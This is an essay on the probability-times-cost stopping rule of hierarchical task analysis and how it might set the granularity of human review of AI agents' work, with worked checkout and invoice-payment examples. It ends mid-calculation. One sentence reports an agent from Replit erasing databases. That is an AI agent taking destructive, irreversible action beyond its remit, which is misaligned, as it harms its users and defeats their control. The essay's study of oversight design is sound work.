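# The probability-times-cost stopping rule of task analysis, applied to the review of AI agents' work

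## What hierarchical task analysis is, and what it means to review an agent's work

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) describes a task as a tree of goals and subgoals. An analyst starts from the purpose of the whole task, breaks it into parts, and breaks some of those into smaller parts. Annett, one of the method's originators, regards it in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) as a way of searching for sources of failure. An analyst could keep splitting a task forever, so the method needs a rule for when to stop. The rule that Annett and K. D. Duncan published in 1967 bases that decision on how often a part of the task fails and how much the failure costs. People who now hand long pieces of work to AI systems seem to face a similar choice when they decide how small a piece of work should be before somebody checks it.

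### Why the method arose

For about half a century before HTA, industrial engineers studied manual jobs by recording and timing workers' movements. This method, called time-and-motion study, suits physical work such as bricklaying, but it became less suitable for factories in the 1950s as automation reduced physical effort and left workers to monitor instruments and make decisions.

Annett and his colleagues met the problem while designing training for operators in steel and petrochemical plants. An operator might lower the temperature of a vessel with one small adjustment and learn only from a later laboratory test whether the product's chemical composition had changed as intended. The movement is quick and easy to copy, but knowing when to make it and by how much takes skill. Annett recalls one case in which even skilled operators were unclear about the cues behind an important decision,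 and a list of their hand movements would not have revealed those cues. An experiment that blocked certain sources of information showed that the operator was unconsciously listening to the machinery, not going by the look of the product.

HTA begins with goals because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes on different days, so a record of their actions misleads anyone who does not know what each action was for. The method also aims to find problems in a task and propose remedies, such as better training or a redesigned control, rather than only describe what happens. It was first used for training, and Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, lists later uses, including interface design, the allocation of functions and the prediction of errors.

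### Operations, plans and leaves

The unit of the tree is the operation, which consists of a goal, the input that triggers it, the action taken, and the feedback that shows the goal is met. In making tea, for example, one operation is "boil the water". The goal is to have boiling water in the kettle. The input is that somebody wants tea and the water is cold, the action is to fill the kettle and switch it on, and the feedback is the click of the kettle switching itself off. Someone who does all this but pours before the click will get bad tea because the water hasn't boiled. Annett thinks that people often underestimate problems with feedback, perhaps because they describe tasks as things to do instead of states to reach.

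Redescription, also called decomposition, means replacing one operation with the smaller operations that together make it up. The smaller operations should not overlap, and they should leave nothing out. By convention the whole task has the number 0, and each further digit marks a further level:

- 0 Make a cup of tea
- 1 Boil the water
  - 1.1 Fill the kettle
  - 1.2 Switch it on and wait for the click
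- 2 Put a teabag in the cup
- 3 Pour the water and let the tea steep
- 4 Add milk

Making a cup of tea requires a plan as well as the list. The plan is the rule for when and in what order to carry out the parts of an operation. For operation 0, the plan might be "do 1 and 2 in either order, then 3; if the drinker takes milk, do 4". Some plans are fixed sequences, and some contain conditions, as this one does. Others require a person to carry out two operations at once, which creates its own opportunities for error.

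A leaf is an operation that the analyst does not break down further. This tree has five leaves: 1.1, 1.2, 2, 3 and 4. The analyst could have split "fill the kettle" into lifting the lid, turning the tap and judging the level. Whether that would be worth doing depends on what could go wrong when filling the kettle and how much it would matter.

### Looking for the largest errors first

The case for spending effort unevenly came from the engineering psychology of the 1940s and 1950s. Annett credits it to a 1951 paper by the American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. *Lectures on Men and Machines* (Chapanis, Garner and colleagues, 1947), a course for naval engineering officers on designing equipment for human use, contains an earlier version with worked numbers.

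Their example is a radar operator who reads off the distance to a target. The radar set has an average error of 10 yards in either direction, and the operator adds an average error of 20 yards. The two do not simply sum to 30, since an error that is too long will often meet one that is too short and partly cancel it. What adds up is the squares of the errors:

total error = √(10² + 20²) = √500 ≈ 22.4 yards

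Suppose the navy buys a perfect radar set. The total error falls from 22.4 yards to 20, a gain of only 2.4 yards, although the old set seemed to account for a third of the problem. A perfect operator with the old set would bring the total down to 10. The effect is stronger when the errors are more unequal. With an operator error of 50 yards and the same machine, the total is 51, and perfecting the machine gains a single yard. The engineers should work on the operator's part of the job first, and they have little reason to change the machine until they have improved it.

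Chapanis and colleagues state that this arithmetic holds only if errors in one part of the system are uncorrelated with errors in the others. If the operator always overestimated the distance when the radar did, and in proportion, the errors would add up to the full 30 yards, and a perfect radar set would reduce the total error by 10 yards. They judged that the condition held for most of the systems they studied.

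HTA applies this argument to the tree of goals. The analyst breaks the task down one level, identifies which subgoals carry the serious errors, and breaks down only those further. The p × c rule provides a test for each operation. The analyst stops breaking an operation down when its probability of failure, p, multiplied by its cost of failure, c, is acceptable. This product is the operation's expected loss, the average loss per attempt over many attempts. Somebody who forgets to switch on the kettle one time in fifty, and loses five minutes each time, has an expected loss of six seconds per cup. Most households would accept that loss, so the analyst can leave operation 1.2 as it is. Chapanis had measured error by its spread and the rule uses expected loss, but both direct effort to where errors do the most harm.

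### Describing, dividing and reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task with limited human involvement, using tools that let it run programs, edit files, search the web or send messages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who use agents such as Claude Code in their jobs. It similarly counts a system as an agent if it plans and acts by itself towards a user's goal, which excludes tools that only complete a line of code.

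HTA defines an operation by what it achieves, and Annett notes that the concept applies equally to a human or a machine operator. An analyst can therefore draw a tree for an agent's task as readily as for a checkout clerk's. But whoever puts an agent to work has to make three decisions about the size of the pieces, which are easy to mistake for a single decision.

One decision is how finely to describe the task in the written analysis, that is, how many levels the tree has. A tree with forty leaves takes longer to write than one with five, and the agent may never see either.

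Another choice is how finely to divide the execution. A single agent can do the whole task in one run, or a program can parcel it out in many small assignments. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) varies how finely an AI system splits up the work while keeping the description of the task fixed. Each decision about value-added tax requires the same five subtasks: classification, jurisdiction, rate, exemption and the reverse charge (whether the buyer must account for the tax in place of the seller). The experimenters did not assume that more calls to the model or more workers would give better answers. They also did not expect Chapanis's condition to hold, since a wrong classification can spoil the four judgements that depend on it.

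At the far end of this scale, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task into the smallest possible steps, on the premise that a model makes fewer errors when it works on one step at a time. No person could read a million steps, which is a good reason to separate how the work is divided from the remaining decision.

That decision is how finely to review. A review is a check of the agent's work by a person, a program or another model that can stop or correct it. Review granularity is the size of the pieces that are reviewed separately. A checkpoint is a point in the task at which the work so far is reviewed, and to which the agent can return if the review goes badly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions several forms of human review: approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the work as it happens, stepping in, and inspecting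 the finished product. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents, finds three common arrangements: the agent pauses for approval before each action that might have consequences, acts and then shows its results before going on, or runs freely until some warning sign makes it stop and ask. The designer has to decide where to put the reviews and how much the agent may do between them.

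Work can be divided into many steps with little or no human review. On n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, people build workflows by chaining together separate steps, some of which call an AI model. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that a person stands between the model's output and the resulting action in only 2.78% of these workflows. One of the exceptions processes invoices in many steps, with human review at one of them. A program cleans up the model's reading of each document, and in ambiguous cases the workflow messages a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

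The confusion is understandable, because "decomposition" is the usual word both for redescribing a task on paper and for splitting up its execution. In practice people also decide how to divide the work and how to divide the review together. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed cut tasks into small chunks partly so that each would touch fewer files and be easier to test. They divided the work to make it easier to review, and used the same chunks for both. But the two divisions can differ. A developer can let an agent write ten functions in one run and then review them one at a time, or assign them one at a time and review all ten together.

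Annett and Duncan made their rule to keep analysts from describing tasks in more detail than anyone needed. The question is whether the same product of probability and cost can also determine how finely to divide an agent's execution and how finely to review it.

Review policies range between two extremes. Under the stricter one, a person approves every action before the agent takes it. This gives the reviewer a chance to stop any mistake but requires constant interruptions, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent requests can make the reviews themselves worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by habit.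 The comparison is weak evidence at best, since most single actions are probably harmless and a plan gives its reader more to disagree with. Still, Anthropic has replaced approval of each action with an automated check as the default. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and holds that people cannot approve each action once the chains of actions grow long. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky an action is and whether anyone can reverse it.

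The looser policy is to let the agent finish and review only the result. This leaves people free while the agent works, but the review comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, such as an agent from the software company Replit erasing databases. The reviewer also has a lot to read at once. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they struggled to understand large amounts of code they had not written, and that they felt they had to reread all of it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

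Few of the developers used one review policy for all their work. One reads and approves every line of serious software, because colleagues will make decisions that rely on knowing exactly how it works. Another is willing to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only has to work in a demonstration. Neither mentioned a formula, but both were adjusting their review to how much harm a failure would do.

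## How the stopping rule works and how analysts apply it

An analyst applies the p × c rule to one operation at a time, working down from the top of the tree. The test is a multiplication and a comparison, but the analyst must first determine what the task is for, what counts as failure and what a failure costs. Annett sets out this work in seven steps, and the stopping rule depends on most of them.

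### From the purpose of the analysis to a remedy

One of Annett's examples is a supermarket checkout, which the task analyst Shepherd studied to find out where clerks needed training. Step 1 is to choose a purpose like this one, which affects how deep the tree should go and what sort of remedy the analyst can offer.

In step 2, the analyst gets managers, supervisors, clerks and anyone else with a stake in the task to agree on its goals. They must decide what objective evidence would show that a clerk has attained each goal, and what would happen if the clerk did not. The analyst can then use the evidence to count failures and the consequences to work out their cost. In Annett's view, people who cannot answer these questions are unclear about the purpose of the system, which puts the whole analysis in doubt.

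Step 3 is to find sources of information, such as performance records, accident reports, manuals, observation and interviews. Serious errors may be so rare that an observer could watch many shifts without seeing one, so Annett thinks interviewing experts is often the only practical way to estimate how frequent and critical the errors are. If the system is new and has no record, the analyst can ask its designer "what if" questions.

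The analyst drafts the tree in step 4, asking what might happen as well as what should, and estimates the probability and cost of failures. In step 5 the analyst takes the draft back to the stakeholders, who sometimes realise that something they have never seen happen could happen. Step 6 is to pick out the operations whose expected loss is too high. In step 7 the analyst forms a hypothesis about why they fail, proposes a remedy and, if possible, tests it.

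The decision about any single operation then goes like this:

1. Establish what shows that the operation has succeeded and what a failure would cost.
2. Estimate p and c, from data if there are any and by judgement if there are none.
3. Multiply them and compare the product with the loss that the stakeholders accept. If the product is no larger, stop.
4. If it is larger, and the source of the failure is already clear, stop and propose a remedy.
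5. If it is larger and the source is unclear, redescribe the operation and go through the same questions for each of its parts.

One operation in Shepherd's tree is "deal with cash payment". Suppose, with invented numbers, that clerks accept a forged £20 note once in every 2,000 cash payments. The expected loss is

p × c = 1/2,000 × £20 = £0.01

or one penny per payment. If the manager accepts a loss of at most half a penny, the operation fails the test. Shepherd did not break this operation down any further. He noted that clerks needed more training in recognising forged notes and coins, which is a remedy, so he had no need of a finer description.

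Sometimes the analyst has to examine how an operation fails before choosing a remedy. For example, half of the forged notes might get through because a busy clerk forgets to look at them, and the other half because the clerk looks and cannot tell. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), a manual for high-hazard industries, training can reduce mistaken judgements but probably has little effect on slips and lapses of memory. Removing distractions works better for those. A manager who knew only the total loss might pay for training, which would probably do little about the half of the notes that the clerk forgets to check.

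Annett defends the rule on the grounds that it saves the analyst work and directs attention to the critical parts of the task. He argues that a search for failures should end when nothing significant is left to find. He concedes that p and c may be only estimates, but holds that the decision depends on their product. An analyst who is unsure of both figures can therefore still stop if every plausible pair of values gives an acceptable product.

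A problem with the rule is that the analyst has to judge how often an operation fails before examining its parts, although examining the parts is how an analyst discovers ways for it to fail. If an operation seems safe at first, the analyst doesn't examine it further.

### Other places to stop

Annett treats the p × c (probability times cost) rule as a default. His "ultimate" rule is to stop when the analyst has all the information that the purpose of the analysis requires. When that purpose is to find failures, the p × c rule is a general way to apply the ultimate rule.

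The advice to stop when the purpose is served is reasonable, but it gives an analyst nothing to calculate. *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* (Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty, 2013) includes a decision at each operation about whether to redescribe it further, but gives no criterion for making it. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three researchers studied how Kenyan nurses feed sick newborns through a nasal tube. They stopped once they agreed that the operations were detailed enough to describe the feeding, but three other researchers might have agreed on a different level of detail.

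Some purposes supply a sharper criterion, so the analyst can decide where to stop without a probability or a cost. Annett describes a study of air traffic control by Crawley, who wanted to know which tasks to consider automating. Crawley stopped at tasks that the controllers could easily recognise and could judge to be especially demanding or satisfying. Annett and his colleagues wanted to score the teamwork of naval crews hunting submarines, so they stopped at the operations that depended on communication or collaboration.

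In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Boring (2014) says that analysts who estimate human error in nuclear plants and the petroleum industry should break a task down until they can identify concrete opportunities for error, then discard the operations in which an error is improbable or would not matter. This keeps them from guessing the probability of error too early, but they have to describe many operations that turn out to be harmless.

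Large organisations often prefer a fixed number of levels. The armed forces, for instance, may divide every job into tasks and every task into subtasks, and stop there. This is easy to administer, but Annett objects that it produces too much detail about some parts of the work and too little about others. At the checkout, the analyst would stop at the same level for "start the conveyor" as for "deal with cash payment".

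Designers of a new system have a reason to stop early. If they describe an operation as "establish the price of the item", they can still choose between barcodes, printed labels and a keypad, whereas "pass the barcode over the scanner" commits them to barcodes. Annett therefore allows them to stop before the description depends on particular equipment. The p × c rule would be difficult to apply below that level anyway, because a step's failure rate depends on equipment they haven't chosen yet.

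The right depth also depends on who will do the task. A training programme for novices may need far more detail than a study of how new equipment will affect experienced staff. The p × c rule can account for this difference because novices fail more often, so an operation that passes the test for an experienced clerk can fail it for a new one.

### Why splitting an operation can defeat the rule

Redescribing an operation can show where a loss comes from, but it does not reduce the loss. This is a problem if the analyst compares every operation, large or small, with the same acceptable loss.

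In the checkout example, the shop loses an average of a penny on each cash payment, and the manager accepts half a penny. The analyst splits "deal with cash payment" into two smaller operations, "look at the note" and "judge whether it is genuine", each of which accounts for half of the forgeries that get through. Each operation therefore fails once in 4,000 payments at a cost of £20, an expected loss of half a penny. Both are within the manager's limit, so the analyst stops. The shop still loses a penny per payment, because the work at the checkout has not changed.

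The same thing can happen to any operation. Take one with failure probability p and cost c, and divide it into n parts that each account for an equal share of the failures. A failure still costs c wherever it starts, so

expected loss of each part = (p / n) × c = p × c / n

Let t be the tolerance that applies to every leaf. All the parts pass if

p × c / n ≤ t, which means n ≥ p × c / t

For any p and c, and any tolerance t above zero, an analyst can make every part of an operation pass the rule by dividing the operation into enough parts. An operation that loses £50 per attempt meets a tolerance of £5 once the analyst divides it into ten equal parts, each of which loses £5. The total loss is still n × (p × c / n) = p × c. A tree with n leaves can therefore carry a total loss of up to n × t while every leaf passes, so the rule allows a more dangerous task when the analysis is more detailed.

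Real operations don't divide into equal parts, and after a few levels there may be no sensible way to divide them at all. But unequal parts only slow the process, because the analyst can keep splitting whichever part still fails. An analyst who follows the instruction to break down whatever exceeds the tolerance will do this in good faith.

The derivation assumes that each failure starts in exactly one part. If the parts fail independently and several can fail on the same attempt, the figures change slightly, but not enough to make the rule work. For an operation that fails one time in ten and has ten parts that are equally likely to fail, each part would fail with probability 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.0105, instead of 0.01.

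Splitting can also distort the estimate of p, depending on how the parts combine. If any one failure is enough to cause the loss, the probabilities roughly add up. If the loss occurs only when several things fail together, an analyst who assumes the failures are independent multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a clerk misses one forged note in ten, and a supervisor who checks the till also misses one in ten. The analyst concludes that one forged note in 100 gets past both. If the analyst then describes the supervisor's check as two separate looks, each with a miss rate of one in ten, the estimate falls to one in 1,000, although the supervisor is working exactly as before. Even the estimate of one in 100 would be wrong if the supervisor tended to trust the clerk, because their misses would not be independent.

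Boring describes a European benchmark exercise, the Ispra study, in which this seems to have happened. Several teams estimated the probability of the same human failure. Some broke it down more finely and arrived at lower probabilities. The organisers considered these unrealistically low because the teams had not properly allowed for dependence between the parts. In a further round, all the teams had to use the same breakdown, and much of the disagreement disappeared. Boring recommends grouping all the actions that lead to a single hardware failure or safety outcome before anyone assigns a probability.

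### A tolerance for the whole task

The remedy for the splitting problem is to set a tolerance for the whole task and share it among the leaves. Call the total T and the share of each leaf tᵢ, so that the shares add up to T. The analyst stops at a leaf when its own expected loss is within its own share:

pᵢ × cᵢ ≤ tᵢ

If every leaf passes, the expected loss of the whole task is at most T, whether the tree has five leaves or five hundred.

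When the analyst redescribes an operation into smaller parts, those parts must divide the operation's existing share. Suppose an operation has an expected loss L that is larger than its share t. The parts' losses add up to L and their shares add up to t, so however finely the analyst divides the operation, at least one part must have a loss larger than its share and fail the test.

Suppose the shop takes only cash, and the manager accepts a loss of two pence per customer for the whole task, including half a penny for handling the payment. The actual loss from handling the payment is a penny. If analysts divide this step equally into looking at the note and judging it, each part has a limit of a quarter of a penny and a loss of half a penny, so both fail. Ten equal parts would also fail, because each would have a limit of 0.05 pence and a loss of 0.1 pence. To satisfy the rule, somebody has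 to reduce the loss. A lamp that exposed three out of four of the forged notes that now get through would reduce it from a penny to a quarter of a penny, which is within the half-penny limit.

If pricing the goods uses less than its share of the tolerance, the manager can also transfer the remainder to payments. This is legitimate because the total for the task stays at two pence, and it is sensible if payment errors are harder to prevent than pricing errors. But the manager should assign the shares from the top of the tree down, before the analyst divides each branch. If every leaf received an equal share of the total, a branch divided into more leaves would get more tolerance, and the old problem would return in a milder form.

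A whole-task tolerance controls only the losses that the analyst can assign to a leaf, so it leaves out failures that arise between operations. It is also no more accurate than the estimates that go into it.

### The cost of further analysis

p × c doesn't include the analyst's time, and HTA takes a lot of it. Annett reports an experiment by Stanton and Stevenage in which nine engineering students received up to four hours' training and practice in eleven common methods of evaluating a design. A week later they applied each method to a car's radio-cassette player, and HTA took them the longest.

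The omission matters because the same expected loss per payment can justify very different amounts of analysis. If the expected loss is a penny per payment, a supermarket chain that takes a million cash payments a year loses £10,000 a year, and a village shop that takes 5,000 loses £50. If another week of analysis costs £2,000, the chain may well recover the money, but the shop would need 40 years even if the analysis eliminated the whole loss. Yet p × c is one penny for both, so if both analysts set the same tolerance below a penny, they would both go on to the next level under the rule.

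A version of the rule with the missing term would continue the analysis only if

N × d > k

Here N is the number of times people will carry out the task, d is the reduction in expected loss per attempt that further analysis would probably bring, and k is the cost of that analysis. Estimating d is difficult because the analyst has to predict a remedy's benefit before finding the remedy. However, d can't be greater than the current expected loss per attempt, since no remedy can save more than that. In the village shop example, this limit is enough to decide whether to analyse further.

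*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) builds a cost of this kind into a psychological theory of how people divide up tasks for themselves. In its example, a person has to get from work to an unfamiliar post office. Planning the most direct route takes effort, so it may be easier to head for a café the person visits every morning and plan from there. The model scores a route by its number of steps, then subtracts the time spent on planning. A subgoal is worthwhile if it reduces planning time by more than it lengthens the walk.

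Whether a subgoal shortens the search depends on the planner. On a simple grid, a subgoal halfway along the route shortened the search for two systematic planning methods but lengthened it for a method that moved at random, because a random search would often have reached the goal without passing through the halfway point. Correa and colleagues also gave 806 people navigation problems on 30 different networks. People's choices fitted this theory better than two rival theories of what an ideal planner would do, but a simple rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, fitted best.

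The comparison with HTA is limited because these people were finding their way through a network, not looking for sources of failure, and because the model counts the effort of planning with a set of subgoals but not the effort of choosing them. Still, the model shows how a theory of decomposition can account for the effort of thinking, so that leaving a task whole is sometimes the right choice. Annett leaves this to analysts' discretion and allows them to shorten or adapt the procedure when the extra effort would add too little.

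### What students and practitioners do

There is little evidence about how people use the p × c rule, and most of it concerns HTA as a whole. Annett cites a survey by Ainsworth and Marshall of 30 task analyses from the defence industry. Only half specified any stopping rule, so at most half specified p × c. The other analysts may have had a rule in mind without writing it down, but a reader of those fifteen studies couldn't tell whether a branch ended because the risk was low or because the analyst had run out of time. A third of the 30 analyses had no diagrams, and only a minority reported their recommendations and how these followed from the analysis.

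Beginners find the method hard even on familiar tasks. Annett also summarises two training studies by Patrick, Gregov and Halliday. In the first, 17 students learned the main features of HTA, including the p × c rule, and then analysed either making a cup of tea or painting a door. They made errors on every criterion, including p × c, and had particular trouble constructing an adequate hierarchy. In the second study, the students did better if their training included practice in recognising the criteria and the typical errors, but a list of steps was not enough by itself. Neither task is a very good test of the stopping rule, because few failures in making tea or painting a door are serious enough to justify analysing the task further.

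Even experienced analysts do poorly on some aspects of task analysis. In *Skill components of task analysis* (Adams, Fisk and Rogers, 2017), 36 young adults analysed six cooking and communication tasks, one before training and five after it. Their first attempts scored low on all criteria, and training improved some scores but left others well short of full marks. Eight experienced task analysts, who thought aloud as they worked from the same task descriptions, produced trees two to three levels deep and also scored low on some of the criteria.

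Adams, Rogers and Fisk also report in *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis* that novices decided how deep an analysis should go mostly from features of the task, such as its complexity, and from features of themselves, such as how much they already knew about the task. Both may be related to the probability of failure, but neither measures the cost of failure. The eight training objectives in the *Guidelines* do not include a p × c test, so people who learn HTA from them would have to learn the rule elsewhere.

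Two other findings in the *Guidelines* bear on whether analysts can apply the rule. Novices rarely stated how to tell whether a subgoal had been met, and some still left this out after instruction. Without that criterion, analysts have no agreed way to count failures, and p has no definite meaning. The researchers also compared two orders of working. Analysts who listed all the main subgoals before breaking any of them down tended to produce narrower and deeper trees, while those who followed the first subgoal to the bottom before starting the next tended to produce broad, flat ones. Listing the main subgoals first suits the p × c rule better because the analyst can compare the branches before breaking any of them down. It is also the only order that lets the analyst divide a whole-task tolerance among the branches in advance.

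### Safety-critical tasks at major-hazard sites

Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots regularly use the idea behind the rule, though usually without multiplying probability by cost. British regulations require sites with major accident hazards to identify the tasks in which human failure could contribute to an accident, and to examine how those tasks might go wrong. Sites usually do this with safety-critical task analysis. The Energy Institute defines a safety-critical task as one where human factors could cause or contribute to a major accident, such as an explosion or a toxic release, or could fail to reduce its effects.

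Analysts have to decide how broadly to define a task before they can analyse it. The Energy Institute warns against choosing "open valve". Opening the valve may be the last action before a release of gas, but this definition leaves out going to the correct tank, determining its level and identifying the right valve. "Draining operation" is too broad, because draining different vessels involves different steps. "Draining an LPG tank" (LPG is liquefied petroleum gas) is about right.

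A site may have hundreds of candidate tasks, so analysts screen them with a matrix. One axis grades the consequences of human failure as high if a failure could directly cause a major accident, medium if it could do so when other barriers are at risk of failing, and low if it should not lead to one. The other axis grades human involvement, from minimal contact with safety-critical equipment to extensive or complex work on it. Tasks that rate high on both get a detailed analysis first.

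The consequence grade corresponds to c. Human involvement is a rough and sometimes poor substitute for p, since a practised crew may do a complicated job very reliably. A UK oil and gas terminal came somewhat closer to p by grading mental load, demands on memory and how often people are interrupted at critical steps. Other organisations leave out p and rank tasks by their consequences alone.

The Energy Institute avoids numerical probabilities for practical reasons. Estimating them can take a lot of effort, it is hard to account for people who deliberately break the rules, and the uncertainties are often very large because relevant data are scarce. The Institute reserves numerical estimates for cases where they offer a clear benefit, such as deciding whether a manual or an automated system would be safer.

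After selecting a task, analysts often draw an HTA tree of it and must again decide when to stop breaking it down. The Energy Institute advises them to keep the possible accidents in mind and to ask whether human failures in a subtask are worth examining. It acknowledges that people have looked for rules of thumb, but says the level of detail is generally a subjective judgement based on experience. Teams often add detail later when a subtask turns out to be more critical than they first thought, which partly corrects their early guesses about p.

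Some practitioners make the judgement more systematic by screening subtasks the same way they screen tasks. Furniss, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing the Performance of Safety Critical Task Analysis*, recommend placing the steps of a complex tree on a risk matrix to see which ones the team should break down further. This is the p × c rule with grades instead of numbers, and it has the known weaknesses of risk matrices. In an analysis of repairs to leaking gas mains, the Energy Institute drew attention to the early stages of assessing the site and planning the repair, because they affect how the crew does the physical work and which precautions it takes. The analysts broke both stages into smaller steps. If they had concentrated on clamping the pipe, they would have missed the earlier decisions that made it safe or dangerous.

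Furniss and colleagues also discuss the effort analysis takes, and describe five approaches ranging from fast to thorough. In the fastest, a team relies on the site's written procedure, does no real task analysis and considers only a few kinds of failure. In the next, the team analyses in depth only where it has found a critical risk. In the most thorough, it analyses the whole task, considers every relevant kind of failure at every step, and has staff rate the conditions that make failures more likely. The right approach depends on the task, its risks, the company's culture and the attention of regulators. One client had asked its staff for three to four days per analysis and struggled to get them. The consultants expected to halve the time by drafting the tree in advance and using specialist software, but they give no measurements, and their advice rests on the experience of a single firm.

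Screening can exclude a task that deserves attention. If a team has good reason to analyse a low-scoring task, the experienced practitioners whom the Energy Institute consulted advise analysing it and recording the reason, rather than adjusting the score to justify the analysis.

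## Applying the rule to an agent's task

An analyst who draws a tree for a checkout clerk can watch the clerk and ask questions. An AI agent leaves a log of what it read, which tools it used and what the tools returned. To apply the p × c rule to the agent, the analyst has to match this log to the parts of an operation.

### Inputs, actions and feedback in an agent's run

The input is what the agent reads, such as the user's instruction, an email, a row in a database or the output of an earlier step. The action is one or more tool calls, which are requests to run a program, edit a file or make a payment. The feedback is the evidence that the agent has reached the goal.

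Suppose an agent has to schedule a firm's payments. The goal is for every approved invoice to have a payment of the right amount, dated on or before the invoice's due date. The input is the list of approved invoices, and the action is a series of calls to the bank's payment system. The bank's list of scheduled payments would be good feedback if it matches the invoices. A message that the bank has accepted a request is weaker evidence, because the bank will also accept a request for the wrong amount. The agent's report that it has finished is weaker still.

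Annett treats an operation as a loop of testing, acting and testing again. Somebody hammering a nail looks to see whether it is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, and stops when it is. Agents work in a similar loop. The model reads the result of one tool call, chooses the next, and ends the run when it judges the task complete. Unlike hammering a nail, many office tasks have no obvious test of whether they are finished unless somebody writes one.

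A single tool call can combine several operations. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 runs in which agents failed at tasks such as changing flights and managing medical records. It first treated each tool call as one subtask, then split any call that combined several logical operations. For example, it split changing a reservation into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and making the change. Separating these operations matters because their failures have different remedies. A program can check the rules for the agent, but that would not help an agent that understands the rules and changes the wrong booking.

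Song and colleagues recorded only the first subtask to fail in each run, since an early mistake can make every later step wrong. For the three OpenAI models they studied, between 27% and 30% of the failures began when the agent did not gather the information it needed, which is a failure of input. A reviewer who looked only at the last tool call might see a well-formed action on the wrong record.

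Their trees come from hierarchical task networks, a technique from research on automated planning that is easy to confuse with HTA. The networks show which subtasks depend on which others. They don't include the cost of a failure, so an analyst would have to add it before applying the p × c rule.

The whole task is also an operation, and it needs its own feedback. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that splits a user's request into at most six subtasks, has an AI model carry them out, and then compares the finished product with the original request. The program includes this final comparison because an agent can complete every subtask and still leave out a requirement stated at the beginning.

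They also tested splitting the work and checking it at the end separately, on 104 everyday tasks such as producing a report from web research. With neither, the average score was 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1, and runs took an average of 28 minutes. The final check alone raised the score to 0.804 and took 30 minutes, while splitting alone reached the same score in 38 minutes. With both, the score was 0.821 and runs took 54 minutes. This is evidence that splitting work and reviewing it are separate decisions, but it applies to tasks whose product somebody can still correct.

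### Restating the rule for review

When the p × c rule is applied to review, the reviewer does not check the steps within a subtask if the subtask's expected loss is acceptable. This saves the reviewer's time, as the original rule saves the analyst's.

In the restated rule, p should be the probability that the agent fails at the subtask and no existing check catches the failure before it does harm. If a program already rejects every invoice without a matching order, p should be based only on the bad invoices that get past the program. Otherwise the firm would pay for new reviews of errors that it already stops.

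When a subtask's expected loss exceeds the tolerance, the analyst breaks the subtask down to find which part accounts for the loss, and considers a review or another remedy there. The agent can still do the subtask in a single run, pausing where somebody needs to check something.

### An invented example: paying a month's invoices

The firm and figures in this example are invented. An agent pays the firm's suppliers once a month. The firm accepts an expected loss of up to $20 a month from any one leaf and up to $80 from the whole task. It needs the second limit because an analyst can get any operation under the first limit by splitting it into smaller ones.

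The analyst starts with five operations and estimates how likely each is to fail in a given month:

| Operation | Probability of failure | Cost of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Collect the invoices | 0.05 | $40 | $2 |
| 2 Match them to orders | 0.04 | $300 | $12 |
| 3 Change a supplier's bank details | 0.01 | $20,000 | $200 |
| 4 Schedule the payments | 0.02 | $1,500 | $30 |
| 5 File a report | 0.10 | $20 | $2 |
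| Whole task | | | $246 |

If the agent misses an invoice, the firm pays a $40 late fee. If it matches an invoice to the wrong order, the firm pays $300 for goods it never received. If it sends a supplier's money to somebody else's account, the firm loses $20,000. This can happen when a fraudster poses as the supplier and announces new bank details. A scheduling error results in a duplicate payment of $1,500 that the firm does not recover, and a faulty report wastes $20 worth of an employee's time.

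The analyst can add up the last column even if the failures tend to happen together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the events are independent. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding which of an agent's tool calls to check, uses the same fact. But the analyst must count each loss only once. If the agent matches an invoice wrongly in operation 2 and then pays it in operation 4, the loss belongs to operation 2.

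Operations 1, 2 and 5 pass, so nobody needs to review how the agent does them. Operations 3 and 4 exceed $20, and the analyst redescribes both. A failure in any part of operation 3 still costs $20,000:

- 3.1 Read the notice of the change: 0.0005 × $20,000 = $10
- 3.2 Confirm that the supplier sent it: 0.0075 × $20,000 = $150
- 3.3 Enter the new details: 0.002 × $20,000 = $40

The three parts add up to the original $200, but the analyst now knows that most of it comes from the agent accepting forged notices as genuine. The agent seldom misreads a notice and only occasionally mistypes an account number.

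Operation 4 also has three parts:

- 4.1 Choose the payment dates: 0.006 × $1,500 = $9
- 4.2 Set the amounts: 0.010 × $1,500 = $15
- 4.3 Submit the payments to the bank: 0.004 × $1,500 = $6

All three are under $20, so operation 4 now seems to pass, although the firm still loses an average of $30 a month on scheduling. Checking the total against the whole-task limit reveals the problem, because the total is still $246, about three times what the firm accepts.

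To reduce the total, the analyst begins with the largest leaf, 3.2, and proposes that an employee phone the supplier before the agent changes any bank details. The employee must use a number that the firm already has, since a forged notice may contain the fraudster's number. Suppose the call stops nine out of ten of the forgeries that now get through. The expected loss of 3.2 falls from $150 to $15, and the total becomes

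$246 − $135 = $111

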